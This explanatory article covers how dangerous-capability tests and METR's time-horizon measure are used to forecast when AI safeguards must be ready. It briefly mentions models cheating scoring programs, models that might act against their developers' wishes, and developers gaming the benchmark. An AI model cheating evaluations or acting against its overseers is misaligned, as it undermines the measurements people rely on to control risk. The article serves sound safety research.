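# Using dangerous-capability tests to forecast when AI safeguards must be ready

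## How capability tests are meant to set the date for safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research by itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers run these tests on their most capable models because they can't tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Its abilities emerge during training without anyone programming them individually. Developers learn of them by testing the model, though *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that testing sometimes fails to reveal them.

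Developers also use the tests to plan. Protection against theft or misuse takes time to build, and a developer who starts only when a test comes back positive may finish too late. So developers and the researchers who advise them track how scores change from one model to the next and try to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive.

### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

Biological weapons are the usual example. The worry is that a model could replace an expert adviser and enable a person with little training to make a weapon that today only a specialist could make. The direct test would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler tasks that require some of the same skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of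 AI developers, describes three common ways to design such tests.

- In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of a model they have already judged safe. This takes days.
- In a bottleneck assessment, they test a skill that experts believe holds would-be attackers back, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
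- In a threat simulation, novices work through a safe imitation of a core part of the weapon work, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often the model's users succeed. This gives the most direct evidence and costs the most.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which a developer says it will need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and advises companies on their safety policies, reprints the definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 provided, to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can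 complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without a human.

These thresholds describe what someone could do with the model rather than a test score, so somebody has to judge which score on which test corresponds to "a novice could now do this". METR's policy director reports in Painter (2025), *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, that companies often ask for the specific tests that can stand for each threshold.

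A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm: securing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), blocking misuse, monitoring, or alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) combines two safeguards for a model that could coach a novice through making a bioweapon. The developer must ensure that no user can get such help from the model and that no malicious actor can steal the weights. Either safeguard alone is weak, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains.

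The lead time of a safeguard is the time from starting work on it to having it working. It depends on who is doing the work. Painter recounts a conversation about a company of 30 people that might have to stop its research and move the entire team onto security to reach the level that these policies require. (RAND, a research organisation, grades that security from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of the attacker it keeps out.)

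### If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of tying safeguards to test results, and Anthropic published a policy of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment describes the general form as a rule that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. Part of the appeal is that people can support such a policy without agreeing on how near the danger is. If they expect it soon, they can expect the policy to require safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks the danger is remote can expect to do little beyond running the tests.

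The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a developer might put the rule into practice. Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for the next level of danger every time a model's effective compute rose fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. Anthropic also designed the tests to trigger early, leaving a buffer of about sixfold in effective compute before the real danger. If a model falls just short of the trigger at one check, it will have at most four times the effective compute by the next, so the test should catch it before it reaches the danger at six times. If the safeguards weren't ready at that point, Anthropic would pause.

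The sixfold buffer is measured in computing power, but a safeguard takes months to prepare, and how many months the buffer lasts depends on how fast the developer scales up. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, the buffer would last about fifteen and a half months; at tenfold a year, it would last a little over nine. Anthropic promised to forecast each model's capabilities internally before training began, but only to inform its executives and board. OpenAI gave forecasting a more prominent place that December, describing its first Preparedness Framework as processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023).

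The approach then spread to other companies, lawmakers and regulators. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies (including a version of Anthropic's that the company later rewrote, in 2026). Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit these rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

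A case from August 2026 shows how little notice the tests alone may give. OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It based this conclusion on expert assessments and on test results from the preceding few days. OpenAI could no longer show that Astra was below the critical threshold, though it had not shown that Astra had crossed it. If a safeguard takes a year to prepare and work starts only after a result like this, the safeguard will be late unless the developer holds the model back for that year.

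Forecasts are meant to let developers start on safeguards early, so that they don't have to pause and build them after a test triggers. Developers would hardly need forecasts if they were always willing to pause, but delay is expensive, and less careful competitors may use it to pull ahead. Both METR and the Carnegie Endowment list this among the weaknesses of tying safeguards to tests. The Carnegie Endowment sketches the reasoning of a company that expects the dangerous capability in N years and therefore gives its teams the resources to have misuse protections and security ready by then. Painter describes the policies as a roadmap in this sense, and thinks they change how executives see safety staff, because work that had looked peripheral could one day become "the rate-limiting step" on building better models.

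### Looking for the ability that comes before the danger

Advance warning requires a test for something that appears earlier than the dangerous ability itself. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, find the same five-step process in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

1. Assess the ways in which future models could cause harm (the threats).
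2. Determine which precursor abilities would appear before the dangerous ones.
3. Design proxy tasks for those precursors.
4. Test the model, making an effort to get it to do the tasks.
5. If it ever shows the precursor abilities, stop development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

For cyber attacks, the threat might be a model that can break into a well-defended company without help. A precursor would be the ability to find and exploit a simple flaw in a single system. The proxy task could be a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. Google DeepMind was using such exercises in 2024, according to *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk by one of its researchers (Phuong, 2024).

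The process assumes, though the plans mostly don't say so, that enough time and computing power will separate the precursor ability from the dangerous one for testers to notice the precursor and act. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, so that a model develops both abilities before it is tested again. Or there may be no gap, because a single improvement, such as a better way of drawing out a model's abilities, produces both at once. They conclude that nobody can justify the assumption rigorously, since no method exists for predicting the size of the gap. Their argument does not establish how wide the gap has been in practice.

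A developer can get more warning by using easier proxy tasks, which trigger sooner but also cause more false alarms. From the outset, METR was not confident that anyone would find measures that catch the early signs of dangerous capabilities without constant false alarms.

Knowing how much warning a test gives would help set the date for safeguards. Phuong said that Google DeepMind's tests were supposed to trigger some time before a capability became critical, but that "very little work" was under way on estimating when a model that fails a test today will pass it. Her own team was trying to replace pass-or-fail results with a measure of how much help a model needs to finish a task. In one variant, a person picks the best of several actions that the model proposes. Choosing among four options supplies two bits of help, choosing among eight supplies three, and a more capable model needs fewer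 bits to finish the task. Plotting the total over time might show when models will need no help. The time horizon, a much better-known measure, serves the same purpose by expressing a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Google DeepMind also consulted a panel of forecasters with strong track records, who predicted in late 2023 that models would reach some of its critical levels in 2025 or 2027.

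### The scheduling argument

Written out in full, the reasoning from test scores to a starting date has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The test measures an ability.
2. The ability carries over from tests to real work.
3. The trend in scores will continue.
4. A known level of ability marks the danger.
5. The developer knows the lead time of the safeguard.
6. So work on the safeguard must start by the threshold date minus the lead time.

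The threshold date, T, follows from the premises about tests, trends and danger levels. The lead time, L, comes from experience with security, monitoring or alignment work. The latest date to start work on the safeguards is T − L.

In an invented example, a developer expects its models to reach a threshold in 12 months, but the safeguard takes 18 months to build. Work should have started at least six months ago (12 − 18 = −6). If it starts today, the safeguard will be 6 months late, and for those 6 months the developer must either hold the model back or go without the protection. Errors in the two estimates add up. If the threshold arrives at month 9 and the safeguard takes 21 months, each estimate is off by only 3 months, but the safeguard is 12 months late instead of 6.

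The threshold date also differs between safeguards. Protection against misuse by customers has to work when the model goes on sale, so a developer can still test the finished model and withhold it. Security has to work as soon as there are weights worth stealing. In the text that METR reprints, OpenAI's High level requires misuse safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. Its Critical level requires safeguards during development whether or not the developer plans a release. For a model that might act against its developer's wishes, Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test after training may already be too late, because training the model and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control.

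Each premise can fail, and the failures move the date in different ways.

A test may understate or overstate a model's ability. A model that fails may still be capable of the task, because better prompts, tools or further training might have brought out the ability. If so, the danger is closer than the scores suggest. A model can also score well because it has memorised similar problems, and in that case the forecast date is too early.

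Even an accurately measured ability may not carry over to real work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers cannot yet reliably predict how gains on specific benchmarks will translate into real-world capability. The danger may come later than tests suggest if a model that excels at tidy exercises struggles with messy operations, or sooner if an attacker finds a method testers didn't think to try.

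The trend in test scores may change. Progress could slow, leaving the developer with a safeguard it doesn't need yet, or a new technique could raise scores suddenly. Painter worries most about models that automate AI research, because it would then be hard to put any limit on the speed of progress.

The developer may choose the wrong danger level. Suppose the tests are sound and scores rise as forecast, but novices can do serious damage with a model that scores well below that level. The developer will then have the safeguard ready on schedule, but too late. The Frontier Model Forum leaves for future work the question of when a capability becomes worrying enough to require more protection.

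The lead time may also be wrong or unknown. A company can schedule hiring a security team and installing known protections, though the work may overrun. But for the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR warned in 2023 that adequate protection might require advances in basic science that take "a long (and hard-to-predict) time". A developer in that position may forecast accurately when a model will reach the threshold and still not know when to start preparing safeguards.

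## The time horizon: what it measures and how it is computed

To predict when models will reach a threshold, a developer needs a score that can keep rising for years and is roughly comparable between old and new models. Most test scores are percentages, which can't rise above 100. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to METR's figures in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

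METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in a paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, and has since changed the tasks and the calculation.

### From a set of tasks to a single number

The calculation starts with a suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. A task of several hours might be to debug a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. METR wants every task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each and finish in an hour.

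METR then finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If one engineer needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours (the ordinary average would be 2.5). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

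METR leaves people who fail a task out of its calculation of how long the task takes. In the original study, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. If one engineer finishes in 3 hours and three others give up, METR records a 3-hour task, which makes the task look easier than it was. There is also an opposite bias. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long a task would take an expert who did such work every day, because the hired engineers start each task without that familiarity.

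METR next connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may produce. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program. The process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

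At this point METR has a list of successes and failures for each model, along with the human time for each task. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success on a task of that length. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The coefficient α is higher for a more capable model, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The resulting curve, called a logistic curve, falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. Some tasks are closely related, so METR weights each task in inverse proportion to the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts three times as much as a task on its own, rather than nine times.

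The time horizon is calculated from the curve. At p = 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so α = β · log₂(t), and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

Take an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
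| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 512 minutes (about 8½ hours) | 23% |

Its 50% horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. A second invented model with α = 2.1 and β = 0.3 has the same 50% horizon, since 2.1/0.3 is also 7. Its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it does better than the first model on tasks longer than 128 minutes and worse on shorter ones, and its 80% horizon is only about 5 minutes.

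The two figures can be far apart for real models too. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. Putting both numbers into the formula gives β ≈ 0.4, a curve flat enough that raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires tasks about a tenth as long.

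METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

METR's published method fits a separate slope β for each model. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried a single slope for all models, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that a shared slope better predicts results on unseen tasks. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so both horizons rank the models in the same order.

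The logistic curve is a choice of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if every extra minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two curves rank the models in much the same order and give horizons of similar size, but they can differ more at 80%. Under exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

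### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, using the time a person would need as the unit. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for 12 hours. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less.

It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR, which then put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the whole data set, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures, compared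 with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

If an attacker can try as often as he likes and can tell when he has succeeded, a model's 50% horizon may badly understate what he can do with it. Five independent tries at 50% each would give him a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if a third of the tasks are ones the model never solves, retrying those won't help him. The 80% horizon is a better guide for an attacker who gets only one try because a failure would expose him.

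METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project could finish in 2 hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time. An 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work, let alone automate that person's job, which also involves other people and goals that no program can score.

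A time horizon is specific to the kind of work it was measured on. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasting when AI will reach a threshold for cyber attacks therefore requires a horizon measured on cyber tasks, and the headline figure may be a poor substitute.

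Finally, the top point on METR's chart may not be the best model available, because METR only has enough staff to measure some models. In mid-2026 it had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all recent models from leading developers.

### How the suite changed between 2025 and 2026

The original suite had 170 tasks. METR first ran twelve models on it, from GPT-2 (2019), which had a horizon of two seconds, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), which had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Most of the tasks used to calculate the horizon took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In March 2025, the suite still had many tasks that the best of these models couldn't do. By the end of the year, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly 5 hours and could do nearly all the tasks in the suite.

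In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, mostly because descriptions had confused people, scoring programs had errors, or models could cheat. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and remeasured 14 models.

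The new estimates mostly lie within the old margins of error, but some changed a lot. The estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for GPT-4 and a later version of it fell 35% and 57%. The models and the formula were the same, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and random noise. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated growth since 2023 is also somewhat faster.

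Switching software from Vivaria to Inspect had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR tested five models and found differences larger than chance would produce for two, o3 and GPT-4o, both of which did better under Vivaria. METR's explanation is that Vivaria's scaffold happened to get slightly better performance from those two models.

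On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its published time horizons. Regularisation penalises large coefficients to keep a fitted curve from following random noise. With no change to the model and no new tests, the correction lowered METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, first published in February, to about 12 hours.

METR next changed the tasks, in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Models did worse on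 the new tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

### The values and their margins of error

METR computes a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, recomputes the horizon for each sample, and measures how widely the results spread. The intervals therefore show roughly how much the horizon might have differed with another set of similar tasks. In the table, the values up to Opus 4.5 are from January 2026, before the correction, and the value for Opus 4.6 is the corrected one that Lee reports.

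| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
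| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The lower limit stays at around half of the estimate all the way down the table, while the upper limit rises far above it. METR's tests can still show that Opus 4.6 is above a certain level, but they are no longer a good way to show what it can't do.

The press has circulated only a rough figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but it gives no interval. A work week is about 40 hours, which is already inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the figure shows very little about how far Astra has moved beyond the models of February.

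METR may still be able to rank models whose intervals overlap, because all the models face much the same tasks, and a suite that is too easy raises all their estimates together. The size of the gap is harder to establish. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, and many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and David Rein of METR stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

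### Why the measure blurs near the top of the suite

METR can estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if it has tasks that the model fails. When there are few of these, the estimate depends on a handful of results.

In an invented example, a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and these ten alone determine the level of the curve, whose slope is β = 0.4, close to that of Opus 4.5. If the model solves five of the ten, its horizon is 16 hours. If it solves six, the horizon is 32 hours, and if it solves seven, 69 hours. METR's real calculation uses all the tasks, so its estimate moves less than this, but its intervals are also wide because, on a flat curve, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

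Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. On the old suite, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With twice as many tasks of 8 hours or more, it fell to 2.3 times. But models soon became too capable for the new suite to measure reliably. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, whose longest tasks take about 30 hours.

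The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have a measured time, compared with 6 of 14 in the old suite. METR relies on estimates for the other 26, because four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of a professional's time and some of them will probably fail. If those estimates are twice the true length, a model's horizon in that range is also about twice what it should be. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, since METR's bootstrap treats the human times as exact.

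*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate the effect of what this leaves out. Including the uncertainty in the human times makes the intervals only 14% wider, while counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Systematic error has the largest effect. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis is new and nobody has publicly checked it yet, though the code is available.

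We would expect this from the formula. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor moves every point on the chart up or down together without changing the slope of the trend, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, without data to test it, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If so, an ordinary engineer would have needed longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be.

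When planning a schedule, a developer can rely less on the estimated level of the horizon than on its growth rate. For example, if the developer decides that the danger begins at a horizon of 100 hours, an estimate that is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction shifts the forecast date by more than one doubling time. Uncertainty about the trend adds to this error.

### Are equal multiples of time equal steps in ability?

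METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and readers naturally see the two as equal steps. METR makes the same assumption in its formula, where β is constant across task lengths, so each doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data, using all 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), which can rise at varying rates but never fall, and let the data determine its shape. All the models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

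The fuller version also estimates the difficulty of each task separately. It uses item-response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students from the same set of answers. A question that even strong students get wrong must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions correctly must be able. The fuller version also accounts for tasks that belong to the same family and for repeated runs that tend to agree.

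The conversion curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, as METR assumed, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were on average hardly harder for the models than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

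For example, suppose a model solves 53% of the 3-minute tasks and 47% of the 25-minute tasks. Its horizon is about 9 minutes. If a new version does 3 percentage points better at each length, it solves 50% of the 25-minute tasks, so its horizon is 25 minutes. The horizon has almost tripled, though anyone using the two versions side by side would barely notice a difference.

To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and the new curve predicted better than the straight line in all twelve. The gain comes mostly from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly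 coincide, so the hours-long horizons for 2025 and 2026 hardly change.

This explains rather little of the past growth. Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. When they rescale these estimates to match METR's scale, the estimates fall almost exactly on METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they match more closely than the recalculated horizons do. METR fits its straight line to a model's results on every task, and the flat stretch is only a small part of the range, so the published horizons have tracked ability even where their values in minutes were wrong.

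The steady climb on METR's chart is therefore real, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. But the chart's time labels for the GPT-4 generation can't be taken literally. Advancing from 4-minute to 15-minute tasks was a very small improvement for those models, because the tasks were about equally hard for them.

Their analysis has its own limits, because they assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number can describe a model's ability, and that the human times are sound. Human time is also a worse guide to difficulty in some other fields. METR found only a weak link between the two in tasks that involve understanding video. The research group Epoch AI offers an alternative that doesn't use human time, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The index covers a wider range of tasks, but nobody can tell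 from a score of 150 what a model could do.

A developer who sets a date by the time horizon has to worry more about the long-task end of the curve, because there is no particular reason for f to stay straight beyond the 30 hours that the 228 tasks cover. If f is flat between a day and a week, a modest improvement could take a model from one-day to one-week tasks between two rounds of testing, and it could cross a threshold in that range with hardly any warning. If f is steep there, models could keep improving at the same pace while their horizons stalled. Fitting METR's straight line to the longer tasks would not reveal either shape, so Nguyen and Fithian want evaluators to plot the difficulty of each new task against its human time as they extend the suite.

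## Why test scores can misstate real ability

A developer can calculate a time horizon correctly and still forecast the wrong date for dangerous capabilities. They will arrive later than forecast if models do worse at real work than in tests, and sooner if the tests miss part of the models' ability.

Either error can be converted into months. Suppose horizons double every D months, and a model's test horizon is g times its horizon in real work. The real horizon then reaches any given length later than the test horizon does, by

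D × log₂(g) months

Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, a tenfold gap delays the date by about 13 months, because tenfold is about 3.3 doublings. A twofold gap delays it by 4 months, and a hundredfold gap by about 27.

This only works if g, the ratio of the test horizon to the real horizon, stays the same. Suppose a model has a test horizon of 20 hours and a real horizon of 2 hours, and becomes dangerous when its real horizon reaches 32 hours. If the test horizon doubles every 4 months, it will reach 32 hours in less than 3 months. The real horizon needs four doublings to get there, which take 16 months if the gap stays at tenfold. But if the real horizon doubles only every 8 months, those four doublings take 32 months, and by then the gap will have grown to 160-fold.

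If the gap between test scores and real ability is constant, a developer can measure it once and add that many months to the forecast. A growing gap makes the slope of the forecast wrong, so the error increases the further ahead the developer looks. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the same kind of real work repeatedly, but most of the evidence on real work comes from a single date.

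### Tidy tasks

METR's original paper lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real work, which Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes:

- A program scores every task, so the tasks are less open-ended and call for less judgment.
- The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require it to be sparing with a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings mostly stay as they are unless the model changes them.

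These differences matter for dangerous work too. An intruder in a defended network faces people who react to him, and one careless mistake may expose him.

Even METR's long tasks are specified in detail. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one in which the model must write software that processes payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. Human experts took almost 24 hours on average, but the instructions run to 3,000 words, so somebody had already worked out much of what the software should do. In an ordinary workplace, Lee points out, it may not be clear what task needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

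To measure how much these differences matter, METR broke them down into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or longer on each. On the messier half of the tasks, none of the models in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. It is good evidence that scores on tidy tasks overstate a model's real ability, although it covers only models from early 2025 and earlier. Even the messier tasks were scored by a program, so they were probably still tidier than most real work.

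Models can also score above their real ability by memorising answers. Of the 170 tasks in METR's first suite, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of the tasks in that collection have public solutions, which a model may have seen in training. Witkin could check only 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven of them had public solutions, and in ten more the tasks themselves were public. METR has since changed many of the tasks. Memorisation would raise the scores of old and new models alike, so it affects the level of the trend more than the slope, unless newer models have seen more of the answers.

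Witkin also criticizes the human completion times. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and the original study had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. METR also paid by the hour, so slow engineers earned more, but it gave bonuses for speed. The fastest person to complete a task received the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. If the average was 4 hours, an engineer who lost first place by working slowly gave up a bonus of 4 hours' pay.

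He concludes that the benchmark is almost worthless as evidence on whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger the world. His objections to the human times don't justify a conclusion that strong. A sample this small could easily make all the times too high or too low, but that kind of error wouldn't change the doubling time.

A developer could also widen the gap deliberately. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then determined the leading models' horizons. Many of those tasks involved machine learning or cybersecurity. If a company trained its model on similar problems, the model might solve one or two more of the tasks, which could make its horizon much longer. The post gives no evidence that any company has done this.

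### Other kinds of work

The gap also depends on the kind of work. In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that models have fairly similar horizons in software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because they perceive images poorly. If horizons double every four months, screen work is 21 to 27 months behind software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage software tasks of around two hours, but its horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about 2 minutes.

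In some collections of tasks, the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether a model will succeed. OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer. The METR note does not explain this result.

When the best models had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why they hadn't automated more of the work that people finish within an hour, such as writing emails. Part of its answer was that an hour-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't extend to most other tasks. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call this uneven profile jagged. A model can match experts on many hard tasks but fail at tasks that most people find simple. The researchers want developers to measure the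 whole profile.

METR found that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, from different starting levels, which is consistent with a constant gap between fields. If a developer knew that screen work lagged software by two years, they could add two years to their software forecast. But METR also measured those horizons with benchmarks, so we can't use them to tell whether AI performance on real work is falling further behind benchmark performance in general.

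### Letting people judge the results

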